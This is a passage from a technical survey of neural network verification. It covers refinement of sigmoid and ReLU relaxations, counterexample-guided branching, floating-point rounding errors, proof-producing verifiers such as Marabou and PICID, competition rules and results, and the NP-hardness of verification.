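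Shrinking the network probably also helps less when the verifier relies on symbolic bounds and a graphics processor, which can handle a few hundred neurons almost as quickly as a few dozen. Merging loosens the bounds and can make stable neurons part of an unstable merged neuron, so the search may even need more splits. Shrinking could matter much more for networks with millions of neurons, where memory is a constraint, but the largest network in these experiments had fewer than 5,000.

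More recent work applies abstraction to other problems. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses Ladner and Althoff's merging to find provable explanations, which are sets of input features that fix a network's answer even if the other features change within a given margin. In their 2025 work on proof production, Elboher and colleagues use the loop to find a small network whose UNSAT verdict should have a shorter proof. They describe it as work in progress and leave the experiments for later. CORA's strong ACAS Xu result in the 2026 competition doesn't show how much merging contributed. Running a current verifier such as α,β-CROWN on the same queries with and without the loop would directly show how much the loop helps.

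## Abstracting activation functions and refining them

Merging removes neurons from the network. Another kind of abstraction keeps every neuron but replaces its activation function with a region that contains the function's graph. The neuron's output can then be any value that the region allows for its input. The triangle relaxation of a ReLU works this way, but the idea is older and began with the sigmoid,

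σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

whose smooth curve rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at x = 0, where its slope is 1/4.

### Boxes around a sigmoid

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) covers the sigmoid with boxes. The method cuts the input axis into pieces of width p. Since the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, the curve rises by at most p/4 over each piece. If a piece starts at a, its box runs from σ(a) to σ(a) + p/4. A single box of height p/4 covers each of the flat parts at either end. The choice between boxes is an "or" of linear constraints, so an SMT solver can handle it. When the solver returns a spurious counterexample, the method divides p by a fixed factor and tries again.

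Suppose a network computes y = σ(x) + ReLU(2 − x) for x between 0 and 4, and the forbidden output is y ≤ 0.8. The smallest true output is about 0.881, at x = 2, so the query is UNSAT. Starting with p = 2 and halving it each time, the method needs three rounds:

1. With p = 2, one box covers the curve for all x ≥ 0 and allows any value from 0.5 to 1. The solver can return x = 2 with y = 0.5, which is spurious.
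2. With p = 1, the last box covers x above about 1.1 and allows values from 0.75 to 1. The solver can still return x = 2, now with y = 0.75.
3. With p = 0.5, the last box covers x above about 1.95 and starts at 0.875. The lowest output that the boxes allow is now about 0.87, so the solver returns UNSAT.

Only the curve near x = 2 mattered, but the refinement shrank the boxes everywhere, and in a larger network it would shrink them for every neuron. Pulina and Tacchella therefore call it "counterexample triggered" rather than counterexample-guided. The number of boxes needed to cover the whole curve also grows quickly, from ten when p is 0.5 to about 75 when p is 0.1, and the solver has to choose a box for each neuron.

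The test network had one hidden layer and predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from the angles of the arm's six joints. The table shows how long it took to check whether the prediction can leave various ranges.

| Permitted range (metres) | Verdict | Rounds | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.35 to 0.35 | SAT | 8 | 1.01 s |
| −0.45 to 0.45 | SAT | 9 | 2.10 s |
| −0.55 to 0.55 | SAT | 12 | 5.66 s |
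| −0.575 to 0.575 | UNSAT | 11 | 4.99 s |
| −0.6 to 0.6 | UNSAT | 1 | 0.12 s |
| −0.65 to 0.65 | UNSAT | 1 | 0.13 s |

All 141 training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, and the network's typical error on unseen examples was 2.4 centimetres. Even so, at least one allowed input gives a prediction more than 0.55 metres from the centre. The queries closest to the network's true extremes needed the most rounds, because only a fine abstraction can separate 0.55 metres from 0.575 metres.

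Pulina and Tacchella also added spurious counterexamples to the training data and report that the retrained networks were safer. They reason that a spurious counterexample marks an input where a slightly less precise network would break the rule.

### Refining only at the spurious point

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, let the counterexample determine where to refine. Their loop has four steps:

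1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines, using DeepPoly/CROWN bounds. Leave the ReLUs exact.
2. Run Marabou on the result. If it returns UNSAT, the property holds.
3. If it returns a spurious counterexample, find the sigmoids whose values are wrong. For such a sigmoid with input a, add a bound that passes through the true point (a, σ(a)) and has one straight piece on either side of it.
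4. Return to step 2.

In the example, suppose the lower line joins the ends of the curve, (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.982). At x = 2 it allows a sigmoid value of 0.741, so the solver returns x = 2 with y = 0.741. The true value is 0.881, so the new lower bound goes from (0, 0.5) to (2, 0.881) to (4, 0.982). The smallest output it allows is 0.881, which proves the property after one refinement.

Wu and colleagues prove that a bound with two linear pieces is always enough to exclude a spurious point, and sometimes a single tangent line is enough. A two-piece bound has a bend, and the solver may have to split on it, as it does on a ReLU. To limit this splitting, the refinement loop adds at most 30 bounds after the first spurious counterexample and doubles the limit each time.

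The refinement loop is sound but not guaranteed to finish, because a sigmoid can always be divided into more pieces. A ReLU has only two phases, so a solver eventually has no splits left to make.

### Fog, shear and other learned perturbations

Wu and colleagues needed sigmoids because they wanted to verify classifiers against changes such as fog, which are hard to describe with bounds on individual pixels. They trained a generative model that takes an image and eight numbers controlling the change, and returns the changed image. They then joined the generator and the classifier into one network and checked whether the label can change while the eight numbers stay within a margin δ. The generator ends with one sigmoid per pixel value, or 784 for the digit images and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, while the digit classifiers had at most 192 hidden neurons.

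An UNSAT verdict covers only images the generator can produce, so it does not rule out violations in kinds of fog the generator never learned. A violation may also be an unrealistic image, so a person has to inspect it before attributing the error to the classifier.

The table compares the largest margin each method could prove, averaged over 100 images, with 20 minutes per query. Each range covers several combinations of generator and classifier.

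| Method | Digits, shear | CIFAR-10, fog |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds only | 0.080–0.104 | 0.120–0.219 |
| With case splits on ReLUs | 0.106–0.139 | 0.154–0.273 |
| With sigmoid refinement as well | 0.118–0.157 | 0.172–0.287 |

Case splits on ReLUs, which are part of the ordinary search, increased the margins by 25% to 41%, and refining the sigmoids added another 5% to 13%.

A second experiment is better evidence for waiting to refine until a counterexample shows where refinement is necessary. Wu and colleagues gave every sigmoid bounds with two or three pieces from the start. On five of the six digit combinations, the average margin was smaller than with no sigmoid refinement. The extra pieces apparently slowed the solver more than the added precision helped it.

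Refinement made a bigger difference on networks that use sigmoids throughout. Wu and colleagues started from PRIMA, a tighter relaxation that bounds groups of neurons together, and tested ordinary pixel-wise robustness on four such networks. PRIMA alone proved 230 images robust, and refinement raised this to 299. On the network with nine layers of 100 neurons, the number rose from 57 to 96.

Wu and colleagues also used the method to compare two digit classifiers that were trained by different methods but had similar accuracy on generated shear images (78.7% and 79.5%). At a margin of 0.1, they could prove the first robust for 37% of images and the second for 74%. The classifiers may still be robust on some of the unproven images, since a query can also time out.

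### Branch and bound as refinement

Splitting the range of x at 2 and bounding each half separately also improves the lower bound in the sigmoid example, and gives the same two lines. α,β-CROWN handles such splits with GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. Ladner and colleagues list GenBaB among α,β-CROWN's core techniques.

Branch and bound on a ReLU network can also be described as abstraction and refinement. The triangles are the abstraction, and a case split refines it by replacing one neuron's triangle with an exact straight line in each of the two cases.

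CEGAR uses the spurious counterexample to decide what to refine, but most branching rules don't. The polarity rule, for example, uses only a neuron's bounds. Reluplex is a partial exception because it splits on ReLUs whose constraints its assignment repeatedly violates.

### Shrinking the spurious region

In 2021, Pengfei Yang and colleagues proposed spurious-region-guided refinement, which uses all the relaxed network's violations instead of a single one. The method first runs DeepPoly. If DeepPoly can't prove the property, the method combines the relaxation's constraints with the forbidden output and uses linear programs to compute new bounds for the neurons, which only need to hold where a violation is still possible. It then reruns DeepPoly with these bounds and repeats the process. If the region of possible violations becomes empty, the property holds.

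The |x| network is a simple example. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and an earlier query was whether y can exceed both x and −x by at least 0.25. The triangles limit y to at most 1, so this is possible only if x is between −0.75 and 0.75. Over that narrower range, the triangles are thinner and limit y to 0.75, so x must be between −0.5 and 0.5. After two more rounds, only x = 0 remains, where y must also be 0 and so can't exceed x by 0.25. Tightening the bounds therefore settles the query without the case split it needed when the bounds were fixed.

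The region can also stop shrinking before it is empty, so the method may still need case splits. Planet's linear programs already included the forbidden outputs in 2017, and CORA's 2026 entry uses a similar idea. According to Ladner and colleagues, it repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs while it splits inputs and neurons.

### Choosing a split from the counterexample

In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) use a spurious counterexample to choose the next neuron to split. They added their method, DRG-BaB, to α,β-CROWN.

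Finding a candidate counterexample takes almost no extra work. α,β-CROWN's lower bound on the output is a linear function of the inputs, such as 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, which is smallest when x₁ is as low as possible and x₂ as high as possible. DRG-BaB tests this input on the original network and returns SAT if the violation is real. Because the input is chosen using only the input ranges, after several splits it may not belong to the case the verifier is examining.

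If the violation is spurious, each unstable neuron gets a score, which is the product of two numbers:

- the size of the neuron's coefficient in the output bound
- the gap between the top edge of its triangle and the true ReLU value at the counterexample

The score is 0 if the bound uses the neuron's lower line instead of the top edge. α,β-CROWN can already improve the lower line by adjusting its slope, while the top edge changes only when the neuron's bounds do.

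In Li and colleagues' example, neuron A has bounds −2 and 18, neuron B has bounds −4 and 4, and both have equal influence on the output. At the counterexample, A's weighted sum is 8 and B's is 0. The top edge of A's triangle is at 0.9 × 8 + 1.8 = 9, 1 above the true value of 8. The top edge of B's triangle is at 2, 2 above the true value of 0. DRG-BaB therefore splits on B, although A has the wider range.

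The polarity rule would also choose B, because B's bounds are symmetric around 0. If the counterexample's weighted sums were instead 0 for A and 4 for B, the gaps would be 1.8 and 0, so DRG-BaB would split on A, but the polarity rule would still choose B.

Li and colleagues compared DRG-BaB with two other rules in the same verifier. BaBSR uses information already available to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. FSB tries out promising splits before choosing one, so each decision takes longer. The table gives averages per query.

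| Benchmark | Branches: BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB | Seconds: BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.7 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.2 | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| MNIST ConvBig (digits) | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

DRG-BaB had smaller trees than BaBSR on two benchmarks and larger ones on the other two. FSB had the smallest trees on all four and was the fastest on three. The large reduction on the Deep network comes from a few hard queries, since BaBSR's median there was a single branch. On the Wide network, DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of queries, but a few very large trees made its average worse.

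Another experiment tested how much the counterexample helps by computing the gaps at the centre of the input region instead. The average number of branches rose from 8 to 11 on the Deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the Wide one. So the counterexample improves this score, though BaBSR, which does not use a counterexample, still did better on the Wide network.

Ignoring the lower lines seems to have mattered more. When Li and colleagues included the gaps on both sides of the ReLU, the average number of branches rose from 9 to 976 on the Deep network and from 578 to 43,855 on the Base network. These averages cover only the queries that both versions solved. Much of DRG-BaB's advantage therefore seems to come from ignoring errors that α,β-CROWN can fix without a split.

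### Comparison with merging

Merging reduces the number of neurons, so each bound computation or linear program is smaller and needs less memory. Abstracting the activation functions keeps the network at full size but reduces the number of case splits. If the triangles are precise enough to prove the property after 20 splits, the verifier does not have to split on the other unstable neurons.

Most of the leading tools rely on the second approach. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the teams' descriptions of all 13 entrants in the 2026 competition, and none mentions merging neurons. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT split neurons or inputs. NNV, which came fifth, starts with a coarse approximation of the reachable outputs, then tries a tighter one if the proof fails, and finally an exact analysis where possible. CORA's description mentions only splitting and input refinement, although its developers also have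 a merging method.

The descriptions don't explain this choice, but several reasons seem likely. Triangles add error only at unstable neurons, while merging can also distort stable ones. A case split changes the constraints on one neuron, so the verifier can keep all its earlier bounds, whereas the basic merging loop starts a new search after each refinement. Case splits also suit graphics processors. Relaxations extend naturally to new activation functions and layer types, while the merging method of Elboher and colleagues depends on knowing whether each neuron pushes the output up or down.

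The two approaches can also work together, since the verifier inside a merging loop can use any relaxation. For example, when NARv ran Planet on its merged networks, Planet refined the triangles within each query and NARv refined the network between queries.

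## Rounding errors and proofs that can be checked

Rounding errors occur in both the deployed network and the verifier. Unlike over-approximation, which can only add spurious violations, they can also hide real ones, so the verifier may return UNSAT when a violation exists.

### The network that actually runs

The formulas in the earlier sections describe a network that computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers and rounds the result of every operation, often to single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits (about seven decimal digits).

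In most networks these errors are tiny, but someone can design a network in which they are large. Suppose x lies between 0.9 and 1, and the network computes

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic y equals x, so y never falls below 0.5. But 16,777,216 is 2²⁴, and the next single-precision number is 16,777,218. Adding x to 2²⁴ therefore rounds back to 2²⁴, and the deployed network outputs 0 for every allowed input. A verifier that returns UNSAT for the forbidden output y < 0.5 is correct about the exact-arithmetic formula, but the deployed network still produces that output.

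The order of additions also affects the result. If a neuron adds up x, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, the result is x if the two large numbers are added first, and 0 if x is added to 2²⁴ first. Processors and software libraries add in different orders, so the same model file can give different outputs on different machines.

### Rounding inside the verifier

A verifier can also make rounding errors. Suppose any negative output is a violation, and the network's smallest output is −0.0000001. If rounding makes the verifier compute a lower bound of +0.0000001, it returns UNSAT even though a violation exists.

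Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that people can exploit rounding errors systematically. For a pretrained network, they developed an efficient search for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks whose architecture and weights make an incomplete verifier return wrong results. The first attack is more worrying for everyday use because it works on a network that nobody designed to mislead the verifier. The second matters if a network's supplier wants it to pass certification whether or not it is safe.

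Jia and Rinard conclude that a reliable verifier must model floating-point arithmetic accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in its own computations. A conservative method rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the true one. In a description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, the PyRAT team claims that the tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic on CPUs but makes no such claim for GPUs. PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU in the 2026 competition, so it is unclear whether the guarantee covers those results.

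Exact arithmetic would also solve the problem, but it is much slower. Several groups therefore have the verifier use fast arithmetic and produce a proof that a separate program checks.

### Counterexamples in the 2026 competition

Until 2025, the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the query being solved. The smallest output of the three-input example network is −1, so a query with the forbidden output o ≤ −1.00005 is UNSAT. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, an input that gives −1 counts as a violation. One tool could then prove the property while another returned a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct.

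The 2026 rules treat inputs and outputs differently:

1. The input must satisfy its constraints exactly.
2. The organisers run the network on this input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing models, and ignore any output values that the tool reported.
3. If the resulting output is exactly within the forbidden set, the counterexample is correct, and tools that returned UNSAT receive the penalty.
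4. If the output misses the forbidden set by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used against tools that returned UNSAT.

The reference program also rounds, so on the 2²⁴ network it would probably output 0. Then x = 0.95 would count as a correct counterexample, and every tool that had solved the formula correctly would lose 150 points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rules make borderline cases reproducible but that the outcome still depends on the software.

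Under the rules, some errors are also harder to detect than others. The right verdict is usually unknown in advance, so a wrong UNSAT verdict is discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, every tool that returned UNSAT gets points for the wrong verdict. The number of wrong verdicts found in the competition is therefore a lower bound on the actual number.

Some benchmarks are better than others at revealing such errors. The vision transformer benchmark leaves out nearly all images with known adversarial examples, and its designers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, about 18% of the queries have known adversarial examples, which its designers kept in order to expose such verifiers. Two benchmarks, SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, serve specifically to test verifiers. SoundnessBench has 60 queries about two networks,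 with planted violations that expose a wrong UNSAT verdict even if no tool finds a counterexample. SAT ReLU has 100 queries about 100 small networks.

Some wrong answers have causes other than rounding. Agate returned invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for output. SobolBox, another entrant, estimates the range of outputs by sampling and optimisation, and returns UNSAT if the estimate contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

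### Proof trees

Anyone can check a SAT verdict by running the network on the violating input, but an UNSAT verdict has no such simple evidence. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended Marabou to produce a proof for each UNSAT verdict. To their knowledge, no neural network verifier had done this before.

The proof is a tree that copies the search. Each inner node is a case split, and each leaf holds a Farkas certificate, the list of weights that combines the equations into a contradiction. Isac and colleagues give an example with one neuron after another. The input x₁ lies between 2 and 3, and x₂ between −1 and 1. The equations are b₁ = x₁ − x₂, b₂ = −2f₁ and y = f₂, and the forbidden outputs are those from 0.25 to 0.5. The tree has two splits and three leaves:

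- Neuron 1 is inactive. Then b₁ is at most 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 1.
- Neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive. Then f₂ is 0, but y has to be at least 0.25.
- Both neurons are active. Then f₁ equals b₁, so b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most −2. But b₂ can't be negative if neuron 2 is active.

For the third leaf, the proof stores the weights −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0 instead of this reasoning. There is one weight for each of the three network equations and the two equations f = b that the splits added. The checker calculates the weighted sum of the equations and confirms that it can't be 0.

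Bound tightening complicates the proof because a certificate may rely on bounds that the solver deduced. A single run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, so recording every step would take too much memory. For bounds that follow from the linear equations, Marabou keeps only two lists of weights per variable, one to justify the current lower bound and one to justify the current upper bound. Each list refers directly to the original bounds and those set by case splits, so Marabou can overwrite it whenever the bound tightens.

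Bounds that follow from a ReLU need a separate lemma. For example, if a ReLU's output f is at most 5, its input b is also at most 5, because the output is never below the input. The lemma consists of a certificate for f ≤ 5 and the name of the rule that Marabou applied.

The checker goes through the tree and confirms that the root matches the query, that every split covers both phases, that every lemma follows a permitted rule, and that every certificate gives a contradiction. This takes only simple arithmetic without division, so it is less prone to rounding errors than the search.

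Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries, and Marabou found 113 of them UNSAT. The proofs for those 113 had more than 1.46 million leaves, about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected 77 leaves across 16 queries. The SMT solver cvc5 then proved each of these leaves UNSAT in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts were right even though some of its certificates were inaccurate.

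This suggests using a fast verifier for most of the work and an exact solver for the few leaves that fail. An exact solver can't easily do all of it. In a later test by Isac and colleagues, cvc5 did not solve any complete ACAS Xu query within two hours.

Writing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by only 5.7% on average. But the experiments ran without the parts of Marabou's bound tightening that did not yet support proofs. If the baseline also ran without them, the 5.7% does not include the slowdown from turning them off.

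A proof can also be very long. A SAT verdict always has short evidence, but the same is probably not true of UNSAT verdicts. If every UNSAT verdict had a proof of polynomial size, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt. A hard query may therefore need an exponentially large proof tree, whatever the format.

### Removing unnecessary lemmas

Marabou stores each lemma when it deduces it, before it is clear whether the proof will use it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes the unnecessary lemmas in two steps. The first traces each leaf's certificate back through its lemmas, as PICID does to find its clauses, and discards any lemmas that the trace doesn't reach.

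The second step looks for certificates that prove more than they need to. Suppose the weighted sum in a certificate has to be below 0, and its largest possible value is −2. One term uses a lemma that lowered a variable's upper bound from 1 to 0. With the original bound the largest value is −1, which is still a contradiction, so the proof doesn't need the lemma. The algorithm sorts the lemmas by how much they contribute to the sum and drops the smallest contributions first, until the remaining margin is used up. (The published condition also lets the algorithm use up the whole margin. The sum could then be exactly 0, which is no contradiction, so leaf certificates need a strict inequality.)

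The table shows averages before and after both steps. Proof size is the number of certificates for leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Proof size | Verification time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 s | 66 → 8 s |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 s | 14 → 3 s |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 s | 1,633 → 266 s |
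| Max-pooling and leaky ReLUs | 55,343 → 34,853 | 61 → 60 s | 2.7 → 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.55 → 0.58 s | 0.32 → 0.11 s |
| SafeNLP (text) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 s | 5.9 → 1.0 s |

On the digit networks, checking a proof originally took longer than finding it, and afterwards took about a sixth of the time.

The first step accounts for most of the reduction, including 80 of the 82 percentage points on ACAS Xu. With a 16 GB memory limit, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. The first step alone eliminated these failures and raised the number of UNSAT verdicts from 82 to 107. Adding the second step made the proofs even smaller, but 11 queries ran out of memory and the number of UNSAT verdicts fell to 104.

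### PICID and a standard proof format

Marabou's proofs use their own format, so only a checker written for that format can read them. PICID instead writes proofs in Alethe, a format the SMT community already uses. Isac and colleagues check these proofs with Carcara, an independent program that calculates with arbitrary precision.

An Alethe proof starts from the constraints of the query and derives new clauses by fixed rules. It ends with the empty clause, which can never be true because it has no alternatives. CaDiCaL supplies the logical steps and Marabou the arithmetic ones.

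PICID has to convert Marabou's certificates, because they contain weights for the equations but not for the bounds. In the three-input example, the equations for the case where neuron 1 is active combine into

i₁ − 3i₂ − i₃ + a₁ − a₂ + o = 0

Alethe also requires weights for the bounds, here 3 for i₂ ≥ 0 and 1 for each of the others. Adding the weighted bounds cancels all the variables and leaves −1 ≥ 0, which is false. PICID does this conversion in arbitrary-precision arithmetic. Writing the proofs in Alethe made Marabou 1.18 to 1.6 times slower on UNSAT queries than writing them in its own format.

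Before writing a certificate, PICID tests whether it gives a contradiction. If it doesn't, PICID marks a gap in the proof that an exact solver could later try to fill. The table shows PICID's results on one core.

| Benchmark | UNSAT verdicts | Valid proof | Proof with holes | Invalid proof | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cersyve | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | 246 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
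| Handwritten digits | 209 | 201 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 558 | 500 | 2 | 2 | 54 |

Isac and colleagues report that more than 99% of the 504 proofs PICID wrote were valid. Of all UNSAT verdicts, 90% had a valid proof. Almost all of the other 10% were for queries that Marabou's preprocessing had already settled, for which PICID writes no proof.

Three of the four faulty proofs came from Cersyve, which has only a few queries, so numerical problems seem to depend heavily on the network. On one Cersyve query, PICID returned UNSAT although Marabou had found a violation. The holes in PICID's proof narrowed the error down to particular branches of the search. A hole doesn't by itself mean that the verdict is wrong, so without Marabou's violation, a user would have known only that part of the proof was missing.

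On ACAS Xu, PICID took 631 seconds on average to reach an UNSAT verdict, and Carcara took 503 seconds to check the proof. With 16 cores, PICID solved more queries, but the average checking time doubled to 1,014 seconds, and 11 proofs exceeded the checker's time or memory limit. Isac and colleagues suspect that the parallel searches, which don't share lemmas, prove many of the same ones separately.

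### NeuralSAT's shorter proofs

NeuralSAT can also produce proofs, but they contain less detail and leave more work to the checker. According to Isac and colleagues, its checker repeatedly calls a mixed-integer solver to confirm parts of the proof. They could generate NeuralSAT proofs only for ACAS Xu:

| | PICID, one core | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|
| UNSAT verdicts | 95 | 135 |
| Proofs checked successfully | 94 | 58 |
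| Checker ran out of time or memory | 0 | 22 |
| No proof | 0 | 55 |
| Verification time on shared queries | 226 s | 49 s |
| Checking time on shared queries | 114 s | 731 s |

NeuralSAT reached more verdicts, but PICID produced more verdicts with a checked proof. On the queries that all methods solved, PICID and Carcara together took 340 seconds on average, compared with 780 for NeuralSAT. A successful check of a NeuralSAT proof is also weaker evidence, because the mixed-integer solver uses floating-point arithmetic and could make the same kind of error as the verifier.

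### Can the checker be trusted?

A checker is much simpler than a verifier, but it can have bugs too. Isac and colleagues know of only one checker for neural network proofs that is formally verified. Desmartin and colleagues wrote it in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The checker doesn't support basic optimisations that verifiers use, so it works only with small networks.

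Carcara is not formally verified, though it is mature and has far less code than PICID. Users who want a stronger guarantee can translate Alethe proofs into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that rechecks every step with a small trusted core.

Another approach is to prove the verifier itself correct, so that individual verdicts don't need proofs. The Rocq-NN-Roll prover does this in the proof assistant Rocq, but Isac and colleagues note that it can only handle networks with a few neurons.

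### Proofs through an abstract network

If a verifier proves a property of a smaller abstract network, the resulting proof doesn't mention the original network at all. Elboher and colleagues therefore proposed in 2025 to split the proof into two parts:

1. The query about the abstract network is UNSAT.
2. If the query about the abstract network is UNSAT, so is the query about the original.

A proof-producing verifier such as Marabou can supply the first part. For the second, the researchers worked out rules for CORA's method of replacing neurons with interval biases. The checker receives both networks and goes through them layer by layer, confirming that the remaining weights are unchanged and recalculating each interval that replaces a group of deleted neurons. Exact arithmetic could be practical here because the checker only has to check the abstraction it receives, not find a good one.

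The example by Elboher and colleagues from the section on merging shows why the second part is useful. The output's bias should be the interval [−0.55, −0.45], but their Marabou encoding gives it as [−0.05, 0.45], the range they had calculated for the output. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the original network outputs 0.2, while the abstract network with this bias would output at least 0.6. It would no longer be an over-approximation, so an UNSAT verdict on it would prove nothing about the original. A checker that recalculated the interval would reject this encoding.

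The proposed algorithm runs the usual refinement loop without writing proofs, so it can use any verifier. It produces the two parts of the proof only after an UNSAT verdict, and refines the network again if either part fails. Without experiments, it's not yet clear whether the shorter proofs justify verifying the abstract network a second time.

### What the proofs leave out

Preprocessing is the most obvious gap. Marabou simplifies the query before it starts recording a proof, so its proofs and PICID's apply to the simplified query. A bug in this step could change the problem, and the checker would then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

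PICID's lack of symbolic bounds is a larger gap in practice, because the fastest verifiers depend on them. Isac and colleagues plan to add proofs for methods that use symbolic bounds and for preprocessing.

Even a complete proof would apply only to the network computed with exact real numbers. PICID could produce a valid proof that the 2²⁴ network never outputs less than 0.5, although the deployed program always outputs 0. One solution would be to compute a bound δ on the deployed network's total rounding error and prove the property with an extra margin of δ. For an ordinary network, δ might be small enough to matter little. For the 2²⁴ network, δ would be about 1, so the verifier would have to prove that y is at least 1.5, and it would rightly fail.

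## Limits on network size

α,β-CROWN has settled queries about a network with 138 million parameters within minutes, yet no known method is fast on every network with a few thousand neurons. Size matters, but it is a poor guide to difficulty by itself.

### The worst case

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved by encoding 3-SAT formulas as networks. The problem is in NP because, given the right phase for each ReLU, solving one linear program confirms a SAT answer.

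The 2026 competition included networks of this kind in its SAT ReLU benchmark, which Edoardo Manino built from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas, according to Ladner and colleagues. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs. The largest formulas have 100 variables and 500 clauses, so their networks have 700 hidden neurons. In such a network, each clause can have one ReLU that outputs 0 when the clause's three alternatives add up to at least 1, much as in Katz and colleagues' encoding. The first output, y₁, reaches 1 only if all of these ReLUs output 0.

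The other 2v ReLUs force the inputs to be 0 or 1. For each input x, two of them compute

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

This equals x up to ½ and 1 − x above it, so it is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The second output, y₂, is the sum of these values.

The forbidden output is y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and the query is SAT exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Without the condition on y₂, setting every input to ½ would make the three alternatives in each clause add up to 1.5, so y₁ would be 1 even for an unsatisfiable formula. The triangle relaxation allows this same point even with the condition, because at x = ½ it lets ReLU(2x − 1) be ½ instead of 0, which makes y₂ equal to 0. The relaxed problem therefore has a solution for every formula, and a solver that relies on triangles can't prove any of these queries UNSAT without case splits.

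Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired some flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and simple constraints on the inputs and outputs. Limiting depth therefore doesn't remove the worst-case hardness.

If depth and the number of inputs are both fixed, the number of possible phase combinations grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, each neuron changes phase along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. With 100 neurons, at most 5,051 phase combinations can occur, instead of 2¹⁰⁰. This limit does not apply to the ReLU networks that encode SAT formulas, because each variable in the formula adds an input.

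The NP-hardness theorem is little help in predicting how hard a particular trained network is to verify. Its proof uses networks built to encode logic problems, which classifiers aren't trained to do, and current tools settle most queries about the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks in seconds. But unless P equals NP, every complete verifier is slow on some family of networks, so good results on one set of networks don't guarantee good results on another.

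### Why parameter counts mislead

The networks in the competition's benchmarks range from about a hundred to 138 million parameters. The table shows how many queries α,β-CROWN solved on eight of these benchmarks. The 2024 results come from *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024).

| Benchmark | Year | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
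|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (photographs) | 2024 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice | 2024 | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators | 2026 | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2026 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| CORA (digits and small images) | 2026 | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Vision transformers | 2024 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 84 of 200 |
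| ACAS Xu | 2026 | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve (safety certificates) | 2026 | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |

The success rates don't follow the parameter counts, although the comparison is rough. In 2026, time limits ranged from an average of 30 seconds per query for CORA to 20 minutes for VGG16. The CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks also left out queries that a basic bound computation could settle.

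VGG16 classifies photographs, and its verification queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. Changing one pixel affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the first layer's 3.2 million neurons, because the layer has 64 filters that each cover a window of three by three pixels. A verifier can treat the layer's other neurons as constants. The 18 successes therefore don't show that α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to large changes across a whole photograph.

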